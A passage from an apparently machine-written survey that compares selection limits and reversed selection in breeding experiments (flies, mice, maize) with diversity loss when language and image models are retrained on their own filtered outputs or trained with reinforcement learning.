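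Sometimes developers can recover a behavior without outside authors. A model that almost never mentions the crossing on its own might do so readily when the prompt asks about hazards. The developers could collect those answers and train the model to give them when the prompt does not ask. This works only if the earlier rounds removed the habit of giving warnings but not the ability. The developers cannot tell from a low rate of warnings on the ordinary prompt whether the ability remains.

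### Correcting a fault and preserving a good behavior

A good habit can resist later filtering just as an entrenched fault can, because the model rarely produces answers without it. Suppose a model includes a warning in 99.99% of its answers, and a later filter for brevity is ten times as likely to keep an answer without a warning as an answer with one. With unlimited samples, the warning rate takes five rounds to fall below 10%. If the rate had started at 80%, it would take two. With 1,000 samples per round, there is again a 90% chance that every answer in the first round includes a warning, which leaves the filter no answers without one to favor. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy, that a reward favoring agreement has almost no effect on a model that almost always keeps to what it knows regardless of the user's opinion.

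Narrowing can therefore help or hurt safety, depending on which behavior it made nearly universal. If earlier filters left a dangerous behavior nearly universal, a later filter will remove it slowly because the model produces few alternatives. A safe behavior that is nearly universal is slow to disappear for the same reason, at least while later training uses the model's own outputs. Outside demonstrations supply the missing alternatives, so they can speed up correction, but they could also quickly undo the safe behavior if they contain the unwanted one.

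Strong selection can also overcome the protection. If a harmful answer occurs once in 10,000 outputs but has a million times the weight of the others, it would make up more than 99% of the distribution after a single step, if samples were unlimited. Shapira and colleagues warn that a few rare answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction in which a behavior changes as optimization gets stronger. Best-of-*n* ranking limits this risk because each round can multiply an answer's frequency by at most *n*. If *n* is 8, an answer that always wins rises only from 0.01% to 0.08% in one round.

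Fresh variation helps a correction start but also keeps it from finishing. Suppose imperfect copying adds a warning to 0.1% of answers that lack one and drops it from 0.1% of answers that have one. If only 0.01% of answers had the warning, copying would raise that share to 0.11%, and the chance of finding none in 1,000 answers would drop from 90% to 33%. But the tenfold filter would eventually reduce the share of answers without the warning to about 0.11% and no further. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows more generally that, for AI systems that design their successors, selection is certain to raise average fitness only when mutation rates are very low.

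Developers can avoid some of this trade-off by protecting a safety behavior while the earlier filters are still running. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops sycophancy from rising, which is a penalty for agreeing with the user. The resulting model stays as close as possible to the one the original reward would have produced. To use such a penalty, developers need to know in advance which behavior they will want to keep, but they usually add a corrective filter after discovering a fault.

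## Breeding experiments that reached a limit and were then reversed

Reverse selection is the closest biological equivalent of corrective selection. Breeders select for a trait in one direction for many generations, then start choosing parents from the other end of the range. Some populations have responded quickly, which shows they still carried the disfavored gene variants, while others, even in the same laboratory, have not responded at all.

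### Population size and luck in fruit-fly lines

In an experiment published in 1968, geneticists tested Robertson's theory of selection limits on fruit flies from a stock called the Canberra base population. They selected for the number of bristles on the abdomen for 50 generations. Each generation they kept 10, 20 or 40 pairs of parents, which made up 10%, 20% or 40% of the flies they scored. They also kept unselected lines for comparison.

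Total gains generally rose with *Ni*, effective population size times selection intensity, as Robertson had predicted. Keeping 10 pairs (10% of the flies scored), 20 pairs (20%) or 40 pairs (40%) requires scoring 200 flies in each case, but *Ni* rises from 35 to 56 to 77 if every parent counts toward *N*. Milder selection did produce larger total gains for the same number of flies scored, but the share kept mattered much less than the number scored.

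The geneticists also reduced the population size of some lines after 16 generations without changing the selection intensity. These lines fell behind at once and gained much less overall, which suggests that chance losses are a cause of limits. But the theory predicted individual lines poorly. Lines given identical treatment often responded differently, especially those with 10 or 20 pairs, and many advanced in bursts, because much of the response seemed to come from a few genes or gene combinations with large effects. An attempt to reverse a single small line could therefore succeed or fail by chance.

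Genes with large effects can also make a gain easy to undo. Yoo (1980) took sublines from fruit-fly lines selected for high bristle number and stopped selection in the sublines. Those taken in the first 19 generations lost little of their gain. Later ones usually lost much more, and in many cases the loss matched a rapid gain the main line had just made. Yoo linked this pattern to variants that strongly affect bristle number but cannot become fixed in the population, lethal ones in particular.

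### Mice at their limits

In *The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse I* (1966), Roberts examined lines of mice that an Edinburgh laboratory had selected for high or low weight at six weeks. After 10 to 30 generations, the high lines had reached a limit near 30 g and the low lines near 12 g. In *The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse II* (1966), Roberts took one large line and one small line at their limits and either stopped or reversed selection.

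The large line did not respond when selection was stopped or reversed, so Roberts concluded that it had effectively exhausted its additive variance. The small line moved slightly back toward its original weight when selection stopped. When Roberts selected for larger mice, the small line responded readily until it reached a new limit, so fixation could not explain why it had stopped shrinking. Roberts thought natural selection was the best explanation, with the smallest mice more likely to die between conception and six weeks of age, before anyone could choose them as parents.

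The small line recovered only partially. Roberts (1967) points out in *The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse III* that its weight leveled off well below that of the original population, so the line must also have fixed many variants for small size. A line can therefore respond quickly to reversed selection even after large, permanent losses of genetic variation.

The large line could also still change, and its weight rose sharply after 20 generations at its apparent limit. Roberts suggested that a rare reshuffling of genes had produced a favorable new combination. If so, the line still had some useful variation that selection had not been able to act on. This can happen when variants with opposite effects sit close together on a chromosome, because animals usually inherit them together and the effects cancel.

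Roberts then crossed lines to test whether they had lost different variants, and found that the four large lines had. Roberts combined these four into a new line, kept 15 breeding pairs per generation and selected for high weight for 18 generations. Their average weight reached 40 g, 25% above the 32 g at which the heaviest original line had first stalled. The new line then died out because its females became too fat to breed.

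Progress in this cross was hard to see for the first six generations. Roberts suspected that selection could make little progress until crossing-over separated favorable variants from unfavorable neighbors. A second line from the same cross supports this explanation. It lost about 4 g over seven generations of random mating before selection began, but then responded at once and caught up with the first line within eight generations.

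Crossing three small lines achieved much less. After 15 generations of selection for low weight, the cross had shown little evidence of any response, and Roberts thought it was unlikely even to match the smallest of the original lines. Combining depleted lines can therefore restart progress, as Robertson's theory suggests, but it does not always.

### Maize selected for oil and protein

In 1896, breeders in Illinois began selecting maize for high or low oil and high or low protein in its kernels. After 48 generations they reversed selection in the low-oil and low-protein lines, and both responded rapidly. New mutations are unlikely to explain such a fast response, so the low lines must have kept enough variants for higher oil and protein despite the long selection against them.

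Durand, Tenaillon and colleagues (2015), in *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection*, cite the steady response of the Illinois lines as evidence that selection had not exhausted their variation. They also list maize oil and protein among the traits that have reached limits. Both can be true, because a line selected for low oil can approach zero oil while still carrying variants that would raise oil content.

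### Fly populations reversed after hundreds of generations

*Beyond fixation* (Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) combined reverse selection with genome sequencing. The study used 20 populations of fruit flies, all descended from a wild population sampled in Massachusetts in 1975. Ten of these, the A-types, reproduce on a 10-day cycle, so only flies that develop quickly leave offspring. The other ten, the C-types, reproduce on a 28-day cycle. The A-types had spent about 650 to 1,200 generations on their short cycle, with roughly 1,500 adults per population. They develop faster, lay more eggs early in life and die younger than C-types, and some regions of their genomes appeared to have lost almost all variation.

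The researchers started a new population from each of the 20 original populations and switched it to the other cycle. In the ten A→C populations, only females that were still alive and fertile on day 26 contributed to the next generation. In the ten C→A populations, only about the fastest-developing 20% of flies contributed at first. The original populations stayed on their usual cycles for comparison. Because the cycles differ in length, the two groups went through different numbers of generations in the same time.

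| Trait | A→C populations | C→A populations |
|---|---|---|
| Time to pupation, early test | Intermediate after 6 generations | Intermediate after 15 generations |
| Adult death rates, early test | Still far from C-types after 12 generations | Close to A-types at young ages after 33 generations |
| Adult death rates, later test | No significant difference from C-types after 51 generations | No significant difference from A-types after 143 generations |
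| Time to pupation, later test | Converged on C-types after 64 generations | Converged on A-types after 182 generations |

For these two traits, 51 to 64 generations were enough to undo the effects of at least 650.

The genomes changed in parallel. Arnold and colleagues measured variant frequencies at about 1.39 million sites in pooled DNA from about 200 females per population. At 599,899 sites the frequencies changed differently in the two groups, mostly in opposite directions. Average diversity rose in the A→C populations and fell in the C→A populations. By the end, no site differed significantly between the reversed populations and the long-established ones on the same cycle.

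They may not have been identical, because the test counted only frequency differences of at least 0.3, and the researchers think the A→C populations may still be adapting. The 599,899 sites also have fewer separate causes than their number suggests, because neighboring sites on a chromosome tend to change together. Many of them probably changed only because selection acted on a nearby gene.

Ordinary sequencing had already detected most of the variation involved in the reversal. It found both variants in the A-types at 93.6% of the responding sites, where the rarer variant had an average frequency of 20%. The other 38,227 sites had appeared fixed in all ten A-type populations.

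To find out whether such sites were truly fixed, the researchers sequenced one A-type population more deeply, reading each site about 767 times instead of about 90. Of the 214,247 responding sites that had looked fixed in this population, 24,004 (11%) had a second variant in at least three of the deeper reads, the minimum the researchers required to guard against sequencing errors. The median frequency of these variants was 1.1%, and a variant that rare has a 37% chance of not appearing in 90 reads. The other 89% of sites may really have been fixed, or their second variants may have been too rare to show up reliably in a sample of 200 flies.

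By generation 65, variants that ordinary sequencing had missed in every A-type population had reached an average frequency of 25% in the A→C populations. All were detectable in at least six of the ten populations, and 72% were in all ten. This consistency partly results from how the researchers chose the sites, because a variant that rose in only one or two populations would have been unlikely to pass their test. Even so, chance alone would not produce such a rise. A variant's odds must grow by about 5% per generation to go from 1.1% to 25% in 65 generations, or by about 9% if it starts from 0.1%.

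### Why the rare variants survived

Arnold and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of balancing selection, in which selection itself keeps more than one variant of a gene in a population. They suggest that many variants involve a trade-off called antagonistic pleiotropy. For example, a variant might improve early egg-laying but reduce survival, so no version of the gene is best in every respect.

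The researchers argue partly by ruling out other explanations. Populations of this size produce too few new mutations to explain coordinated changes at thousands of sites. Stray flies are also an unlikely source, because C-types are still pupae when A-types reproduce, and the same variants would have had to enter several populations at about the same time. They also argue that drift should have eliminated such rare variants over about 1,000 generations, given their estimated average effective population size of 897.

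The argument from drift does not conclusively show that balancing selection preserved the variation. With an effective size of 897, drift alone takes about 1,240 generations to halve a population's diversity, so much of the variation could have survived without balancing selection. A variant that is rare now may also have been common for much of the experiment. If selection reduced its odds by only 0.7% per generation, the variant would take 650 generations to fall from a frequency of 50% to 1%. Such weak selection could make the same variants rare in all ten populations, although drift would then remove some of them.

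Other evidence favors the researchers' view. They cite earlier work on this system that found more remaining variation than simulations of drift and directional selection predicted. They also cite an experiment on seed beetles in which relaxing a trade-off between the sexes led to large, repeatable changes at sites that already showed signs of balancing selection. A recent analysis suggests that trade-offs can preserve both variants under broader conditions than theorists long believed.

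Arnold and colleagues still call antagonistic pleiotropy a working hypothesis. They acknowledge that it may only weaken selection against a variant, without holding the variant at a stable frequency. Deep sequencing of several A-type populations at different times could help distinguish these possibilities, because rare variants should stay at roughly the same frequencies under balancing selection but keep declining if they are being lost.

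### When a trait stops but variation remains

Durand and colleagues selected maize for early or late flowering for 16 generations. They started from two inbred lines with very little genetic variation, kept about ten plants per population in each generation and fertilized each plant with its own pollen. The early families kept flowering earlier throughout the experiment. Of the five late families that continued past generation 7, three stopped responding and another slowed sharply. The fifth kept flowering later until generation 14, when the researchers had to drop it because its plants flowered too late in the season to produce viable offspring.

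The three families that reached a limit still had genetic variation. In some generations, genetic differences between the parent plants accounted for 37% to 56% of the variance in flowering time, although the median figures were only 3% to 21%. The researchers could not use these differences to delay flowering further because the latest-flowering plants had low fertility, so earlier-flowering plants became the parents of the next generation. The length of the northern European growing season was the obstacle, and flowering would probably have become later still in a warmer climate.

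Genetic markers would have misled anyone estimating how much variation was left. Durand and colleagues found only 42 markers that varied at the start, and by generation 7 every selected plant had two identical copies of each. But the early families kept responding to selection for another nine generations. The researchers could not tell whether the markers had missed new mutations or whether changing interactions among a few genes had created usable variation.

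A better environment can remove such a limit. Groen Kennisnet's *Selection limits*, a page on a Dutch agricultural website, describes quail that breeders selected for body weight at four weeks. One line reached a limit around generation 25, but the limit disappeared when the birds got a better diet.

The plateau in a long-running experiment on mice is harder to explain. Careau, Wolak and colleagues (2013), in *Limits to Behavioral Evolution*, analyzed 31 generations of selection for how far mice chose to run on a wheel. The data cover 17,988 mice from four selected and four unselected lines, each with about ten breeding pairs per generation. Mice in the selected lines eventually ran 2.5 to 3 times as far as the others, but the increase stopped at around generation 20. The selected lines had less additive genetic variance than the unselected lines, but the difference was too small to explain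 the plateau. Natural selection against running farther also seems an unlikely cause, judging by litter sizes and the number of offspring the best runners left.

Hillis, Yadgary and colleagues (2024), in *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice*, examined DNA from the same lines at generation 22, near the start of the plateau. In the 13 regions of the genome that most clearly distinguished selected from unselected lines, only 8.8% of the variable sites were fixed in the selected lines, compared with 9.2% in the unselected ones. Running had stopped increasing long before selection had fixed most of the relevant variants.

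Hillis and colleagues suggest that a physical constraint such as joint pain may cap how far a mouse can run. If any five of ten favorable variants are enough to reach the cap, selection no longer favors any particular five, so the variants' frequencies can change while running stays the same. Simulations with a cap produced a clear plateau, while those without one showed slower but continuing gains.

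Of the sites that distinguished the simulated selected lines at generation 22, 23% still did so at generation 61, after allowing for sampling error. In the real mice, only 9% did, which suggests that something besides the cap, perhaps interactions between genes, was also at work. Reversing selection would directly test whether usable variation remains, because running should fall quickly if it does.

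Population size may help explain why some lines fix their variants and others do not. Durand and colleagues compare chickens bred for high or low body weight for 50 generations with maize bred for more ears per plant for 30. The chickens had an effective population size of about 35, and the high and low lines fixed opposite variants in many parts of the genome. The maize had an effective population size of about 500 and more than tripled its number of ears without fixing any variants.

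### What carries over to retrained models

A model whose score has stopped rising may also have variation left. It may have reached the scorer's maximum, or a second filter may be discarding the highest-scoring outputs, as the growing season eliminated the latest-maturing maize plants. Developers could test for remaining variation by reversing the filter for a few rounds. They would need to measure how far the score moves as well as how quickly, since Roberts's small mice responded readily to reversed selection but never returned to their original weight.

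A behavior that seems to have disappeared may also be too rare to appear in the samples drawn, like the variants that ordinary sequencing missed. The fly results show that rare variants can contribute to a recovery, but they are weaker evidence that rare variants are enough on their own, because most of the sites that responded already showed variation before the reversal.

Roberts's crossed mice seem to have needed their genes reshuffled to separate favorable variants from unfavorable ones. A model that copies its training text accurately has no equivalent process, so waiting a few rounds before selecting, as Roberts did with the second line, would not help it.

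Flies carry two copies of most genes, which can hide a recessive variant from selection. If the variant has a frequency of 1%, about 2% of flies carry one copy without showing its effect, and only one in 10,000 carries two. A model's output has no second copy to mask a behavior, so a filter that penalizes warnings acts on every warning the model produces. The closest equivalent to a hidden variant is a behavior that appears only on prompts outside the loop. The filter never scores that behavior, although training on other prompts can still weaken it.

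If Arnold and colleagues are right, the rare fly variants survived because they had some benefit even on the short cycle. Warnings have no such benefit if the clarity filter always penalizes them. Developers could give them one by including prompts on which warnings improve the score. Without such prompts or outside samples, a loop that keeps only a few outputs per round could lose the variation that reverse selection needs, as Roberts's large mice did.

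## Experiments that retrain models on their own filtered outputs

Retraining loops often stop improving after a few rounds, much as Roberts's mice reached a limit. A plateau does not show that variation has run out in either case, so experiments have to measure variation separately. Only one of three recent multi-round experiments with language models measured it.

### Loops that stop improving

In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to rewrite mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In each round, the model wrote several new versions of each proof. A filter identified the versions that passed Lean's check and ranked them by how much they improved on the original. The researchers then trained the model to prefer better versions to worse or failed ones, mixing in examples from earlier rounds. They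 ran separate loops for three goals: shorter proofs, more modular proofs, and fewer references to named results from elsewhere.

Ferro and Lopez de Lacalle (2026), in *Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning*, built a shopping assistant from Llama 3.1 8B that looks up products before it answers. Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy, and only answers that scored 5 entered the training data. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote the data for the first round, and the assistant wrote the data for later rounds. Each round retrained the original 8B model, so changes passed from one round to the next only through the training data.

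The table's proof columns show how much the best of 16 attempts improved on the original proof, averaged over a test set. The last column shows the judge's average score for the assistant.

| Round | Shorter proofs | More modular proofs | Fewer named results | Shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.236 | 0.007 | 0.056 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 0.265 | 0.062 | 0.137 | 3.51 |
| 2 | 0.318 | 0.134 | 0.206 | 3.56 |
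| 3 | 0.330 | 0.143 | 0.165 | 3.59 |
| 4 | 0.299 | 0.096 | – | 3.63 |
| 5 | – | – | – | 3.67 |
| 6 | – | – | – | 3.63 |

The first two rounds produced 87% of the peak gain in shortness, 93% of the gain in modularity and all of the gain in the third column. The assistant made 82% of its progress in the first round, but a larger model wrote that round's data, so much of that progress may come from imitating a stronger model. The drop in the sixth round is no larger than the gains in the fourth and fifth, and it could be noise in the judge's scores.

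Human grading of 200 answers showed the same pattern. The untrained 8B model, with worked examples in its prompt, correctly answered 31% of clothing questions and 42% of furniture questions. One round of training raised these figures to 65% and 75%, and the full loop raised them to 67% and 82%.

Neither experiment measured variation. Ahuja and colleagues interpret their plateau as saturation, in which the model had already learned the most common and productive rewrites and later rounds contained few new ones. That is plausible, but their scores can't confirm it, because the best of 16 attempts depends on both the average score and the spread. If scores followed a bell curve, the best of 16 would lie about 1.77 standard deviations above the average, so a 10% loss of spread would cancel a gain of 0.18 standard deviations in the average.

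Failed proofs might explain part of the decline. In the loop that reduced named results, the share of proofs that passed Lean's check fell from 75% in the original model to 46% after two rounds and 37% after three. The researchers think larger edits improve a proof more when they succeed but also fail more often. In the modularity loop, however, the share that passed stayed at 58% between the third and fourth rounds, while the share of theorems with an improved proof fell from 11.8% to 6.5%, so something other than failed proofs caused that drop, possibly a loss of variation.

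The judge rated only the shopping assistant's final answers, but the average number of steps the assistant took to reach one also changed, falling from 3.3 after the first round to 2.8 at the end. Its performance was also uneven across types of request. The final assistant handled 95% of 44 requests to add something to the cart but only 41% of 17 questions about a product's details. The 70B model, working from examples in its prompt, handled 68% and 76%, respectively. These samples are small and the two models differ in size, so this is weak evidence that the loop caused the imbalance, but it shows how a rising average can hide a weakness in one kind of answer.

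### Diversity over six rounds of mathematics training

In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) measured diversity in each of six training rounds. Before the first round, they trained Mistral-7B on human solutions to problems from either GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, or MATH, a harder set. In each round, they sampled 10 or 50 solutions per training problem and sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. They then paired up to five correct solutions with incorrect ones and trained the current model to prefer the correct solution in each pair.

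The two main measures of diversity, one based on distinct word sequences and the other on numerical representations of the solutions' meanings, both fell steadily in the standard loop. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 10 to 12 percentage points on GSM8K and by 2 to 4 on MATH, usually peaking between the fourth and sixth rounds. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 50 attempts hardly changed, so the loop seems to have made existing correct solutions more likely without adding many new ones.

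Diversity fell most on easy problems. The diversity of correct solutions fell by 44% on problems that the model solved at least 80% of the time, compared with 20% on problems that it solved less than 20% of the time. A correctness filter discards the fewest solutions on easy problems, so discarding wrong answers cannot be the main cause. The training step is a more likely cause, because it raises the probability of a few sampled solutions at the expense of other correct ones, and its effects can spread from one problem to another.

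Qin and colleagues then tried to preserve diversity by changing which solutions entered the pairs. They pooled solutions from all earlier rounds, removed extreme outliers, and repeatedly added the remaining solution that most increased the selected set's diversity. The table compares this method with the standard loop at 50 samples per problem, using each loop's best round. The diversity figures are for correct solutions.

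| Problem set and loop | Distinct word sequences | Diversity of meaning | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, standard | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K, diverse selection | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| MATH, standard | 0.612 | 0.228 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| MATH, diverse selection | 0.692 | 0.273 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

The new method made solutions more varied without lowering single-attempt accuracy, but the model did not solve more problems when given 50 attempts at each. It had almost no room to improve on GSM8K, but it had plenty on MATH, where it solved slightly fewer. A later filter can use only variation in the trait it scores, so gains on a general measure of diversity may not make a model easier to correct.

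Adding stored solutions from earlier rounds did not consistently increase diversity on its own. With 50 samples per problem, it raised the measure of distinct word sequences from 0.309 to 0.348 on GSM8K and from 0.612 to 0.635 on MATH. With ten samples per problem, it raised the measure only from 0.345 to 0.350 on GSM8K and lowered it slightly on MATH. When the researchers selected for diversity, a pool of stored solutions that grew from 10 to 60 per problem preserved more diversity than a pool of the same size drawn afresh from the current model. The stored pool also required fewer samples, 60 per problem over six rounds instead of 210. This fits the theory that developers can't easily recover lost variation by drawing more samples from a model that has already narrowed.

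The standard loop narrowed the model more when it drew 50 samples per problem instead of 10, with the measure of distinct word sequences on GSM8K falling from 0.345 to 0.309. Drift theory would predict no such loss, but the loop used at most five pairs per problem in either case, so most of the extra samples were not used for training. A larger sample is also more likely to contain both a correct and an incorrect solution, which gives more problems a usable pair. The 50-sample model may therefore have narrowed further because it received more training.

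### Image loops without a filter

If training itself narrows a model, a model retrained on its own unfiltered outputs should also change over time. Yoon and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion v1.5, a model that generates images from text prompts. They trained it on one of four image sets: Pokémon, illustrations, butterflies or celebrity faces. In each round, they generated one image per prompt, kept every image and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the results.

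Image quality, measured by the Fréchet distance, worsened in all four sets within six rounds. This distance compares the average and spread of visual features in the generated images with those in the originals. The researchers varied 11 other settings, including the learning rate, the number of images and the wording of the prompts, and in each case the distance roughly doubled or grew more over the six rounds. It did so even when 90% of the training images in every round were real.

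Guidance strength had the largest effect. At each step of generation, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it. The sampler multiplies the difference between the two by the guidance strength and adds the result to the prediction without the prompt. A strength of 1 gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and higher strengths exaggerate the prompt's influence.

With a guidance strength of 7.5, a common default, images developed harsh details, repeated patterns and oversaturated colors. With a strength of 1, they became blurrier each round until they lost all structure. Intermediate strengths slowed both kinds of damage, and the best value was about 2.5 for Pokémon and the illustrations and 1.5 for butterflies and faces.

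Fréchet distance can rise because the generated images become less varied or because their average changes. To check for lost variety, Yoon and colleagues measured recall, which estimates how much of the variety in the real images the generated ones cover. Recall fell substantially in every experiment, so the loop reduced variety as well as shifting the average.

The breeding model from the theory sections reproduced one part of this change, the amount of fine detail in the images. Yoon and colleagues matched a strength of 7.5 to a breeder who keeps the 5% of images with the most detail, a strength of 2.5 to one who keeps half the images and slightly favors detail, and a strength of 1 to one who keeps the 30% with the least detail. The predicted averages closely followed the measured ones over six rounds. Because the researchers chose the percentages to represent these settings, the match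 shows that selection can describe the trend, but it doesn't show that the sampler discards images in those proportions.

They also avoided tuning the guidance strength for each image set by leaving out the prompt for 20% of the training examples and gradually lowering the guidance strength as each image formed. The combination worked about as well as the best fixed strength on all four sets.

These results make it harder to isolate a filter's effect by switching it off, because sampler settings can favor some outputs even when developers keep every output. Top-p truncation did this in Sumit's unfiltered loop.

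Le's experiment with OPT-125m provides a better comparison. One loop kept the likeliest half of the samples, and the other kept a random half. Both used the same learner and kept the same number of samples, so the difference in how many rare words survived comes from the choice of filter. The losses in the random-half loop come from the learner, the sampler and chance. The filter's share of the losses may be quite different when it scores correctness or safety, since Le's filter directly favored common words.

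### Narrowing within one training run

A model can also narrow without seeing any of its own outputs. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, trained Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on outside solutions to mathematics problems. They made ten passes over 30,000 examples. At several points, they drew 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem and measured three kinds of diversity:

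- the share of final answers that were distinct
- the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations
- how much the solutions differed in meaning

All three fell as training continued. By the end, the model put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem. Pass@1 kept rising, but Pass@k for larger *k* peaked early and then fell. Gilestro's image networks sharpened in a similar way when he retrained them on their own outputs, so ordinary overtraining may cause part of the narrowing in a language model's self-training loop.

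Success rates on individual problems also moved toward 0% or 100%, which explains why the two measures diverged, as in the earlier example of two problems. Dang and colleagues prove that average Pass@k is at most

1 − (*e*² + *v*)^(*k*/2),

where *e* is the average failure rate and *v* is the variance of the failure rate across problems. Training can lower *e* and still reduce Pass@k if it raises *v* enough.

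Dang and colleagues averaged the model's final weights equally with those from the end of the first pass. This recovered almost all of the lost Pass@k and gave a higher Pass@1 than the final model. Sampling at a higher temperature also raised Pass@k, but never to the averaged model's level, and it lowered average accuracy. Gilestro's language models lost accuracy when he merged them with their ancestors, perhaps because his models were learning a new skill in each round, while Dang and colleagues averaged two stages of training on the same task.

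When the researchers continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the averaged model also reached a higher Pass@1 with less data than either the final model or an earlier, more diverse one. The final model improved slowly, which the researchers attribute to its low coverage of possible solutions. This supports the prediction that lost variation weakens a model's response to a later filter, but the later filter here rewarded the same kind of behavior as the earlier training, and the averaged and final models differed in more than their diversity.

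Dang and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning can remove variation among equally good answers. In their simplified model, several good answers earn the same reward and one bad answer earns nothing. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, training eventually leaves only one good answer. In Ferbach's curation model, by contrast, equally good outputs keep their original proportions.

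The difference comes from learning through random samples. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the average step for a good answer is proportional to its own probability times the probability of the bad answer. While the bad answer remains, common good answers therefore become more likely relative to rare ones. Once the bad answer is almost gone, the average step is close to zero, and chance determines which good answer survives, as in drift. Adding the penalty prevents this collapse, and the good answers settle in their starting proportions. The penalty therefore preserves the model's initial variety but can't add to it.

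### Training on problems the model already solves

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked which training examples cause the loss of diversity. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems from MATH. In each pass, the model attempted every problem eight times, and an automatic checker rewarded correct answers.

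The benefits came before the harms. Between the 5th and 20th passes, Pass@1 on two harder problem sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the full run, the share of training devoted to problems the model solved at least seven times out of eight grew from 16% to 64%.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to how quickly Pass@k reaches its maximum. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, it is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't improve Pass@256, but it can still make the solutions more alike and weaken the model's performance on other problems. They conclude that most updates in standard training don't extend the set of problems the model can solve.

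One success in eight attempts is weak evidence, though. A problem with a true success rate of 0.1% has only a 0.8% chance of being solved at least once in eight attempts, but when it is, its Pass@256 is still only 23%. In a separate calculation that allows for this uncertainty, improving a problem solved once in eight attempts is estimated to be worth about 3% as much as improving one never solved. The paper's conclusion therefore holds on average, but not for some very hard problems that the model happened to solve.

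The researchers tested the explanation by training only on problems with a particular number of successes. When they used only problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, Pass@256 rose above the original model's level on two difficult problem sets. Training only on problems with more successes could lower Pass@256, and the declines were larger for easier problems. This is stronger evidence than the timing of the losses because the researchers changed which problems the model trained on.

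A loop that trains only on correct outputs could not reproduce the gain, because it has nothing to train on when all eight attempts fail. Chen's method instead lowers the probability of the failed attempts, which leaves more probability for other answers, including correct ones the model has not yet sampled. The correct-only loop is more likely to reproduce the losses on easy problems, because its filter keeps supplying examples of problems the model already solves. Later rounds may then reduce variety without improving the model.

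The researchers also tracked the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during standard training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. Some of these changes must be chance, since a model with a one-in-256 chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts 37% of the time. Even so, a drop in the total number of solvable problems can hide real gains on individual ones.

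Chen and colleagues then designed a method that gives most of the weight to unsolved problems and ignores those the model often solves. Its Pass@256 matched or exceeded the original model's on all four test sets, but its Pass@1 was 1 to 2.5 percentage points below that of the best competing method. Stopping training early was a compromise that took less compute. For a competing method that puts less weight on rewarding successes, stopping after 5 passes instead of 20 raised Pass@256 on MinervaMath, one of the harder sets, from 77.9% to 79.4% but lowered Pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%.

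### Why studies disagree about lost diversity

Reinforcement learning does not always appear to reduce diversity. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement-trained models with their starting models at *k* up to 10 and found no consistent collapse in diversity.

The choice of *k* could explain much of the disagreement. The table uses Chen's results for GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, and shows the trained model's Pass@k minus the original model's, in percentage points. MATH-500 has 500 problems from MATH, and AIME 2025 has 30 harder competition problems.

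| *k* | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +13.0 | +3.4 |
| 4 | +0.8 | +3.1 |
| 8 | −1.6 | +1.7 |
| 16 | −2.5 | −0.1 |
| 64 | −3.0 | −0.7 |
| 256 | −3.2 | −6.6 |

Testing only up to *k* = 4 would show no loss on either set. At *k* = 8, the trained model is behind on one set but not the other, and at *k* = 256 it is behind on both. Losses appear at a larger *k* on harder problems because the original model needs more attempts to benefit from its variety. A limit of 10 is therefore low for AIME problems. The AIME figures are imprecise, however, because the gap at *k* = 256 is only two problems.

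The starting model may matter too. Chen and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not been fine-tuned on solutions from a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). Most of the small reinforcement-trained models that Hochlehnert and colleagues examined in detail started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which its developers had already fine-tuned on such solutions. That fine-tuning may have narrowed the model, as outside solutions narrowed Dang's models, and left less variation for reinforcement learning to remove.

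Reinforcement learning also changed these small models very little. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that most of the reported accuracy gains fell within the starting model's variation between test runs. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. Across the sets they tested, the standard deviation of Pass@1 between runs ranged from 5 to 15 points, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs. Noise this large could easily hide a loss of two or three points, and a model that barely changed may have had little diversity to lose.

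The scoring rule also affects the baseline. Chen and colleagues accepted a solution if any of its marked answers was correct, which raised the original model's scores on every test set. A stricter rule would mark some of the original model's correct solutions wrong because of their format. Training that only taught the model to format its answers correctly would then raise Pass@k and could hide a loss of variety.

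Chen's results directly measure the effect of *k*, because the models and problems stay the same while *k* changes, but not the effect of the starting model, since all the training began from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Researchers could separate the two effects by applying the same reinforcement learning to two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on a reasoning model's solutions and one not, then comparing their Pass@*k* up to at least *k* = 256 over repeated runs.

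## What released model families show at each stage of training

Some developers publish a copy of a model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of its training. Researchers can sample from these checkpoints to see at which stage the outputs narrow. These comparisons are observational, unlike some of the retraining experiments, in which researchers changed a filter while holding the rest of the training fixed.

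### One base model, three training routes

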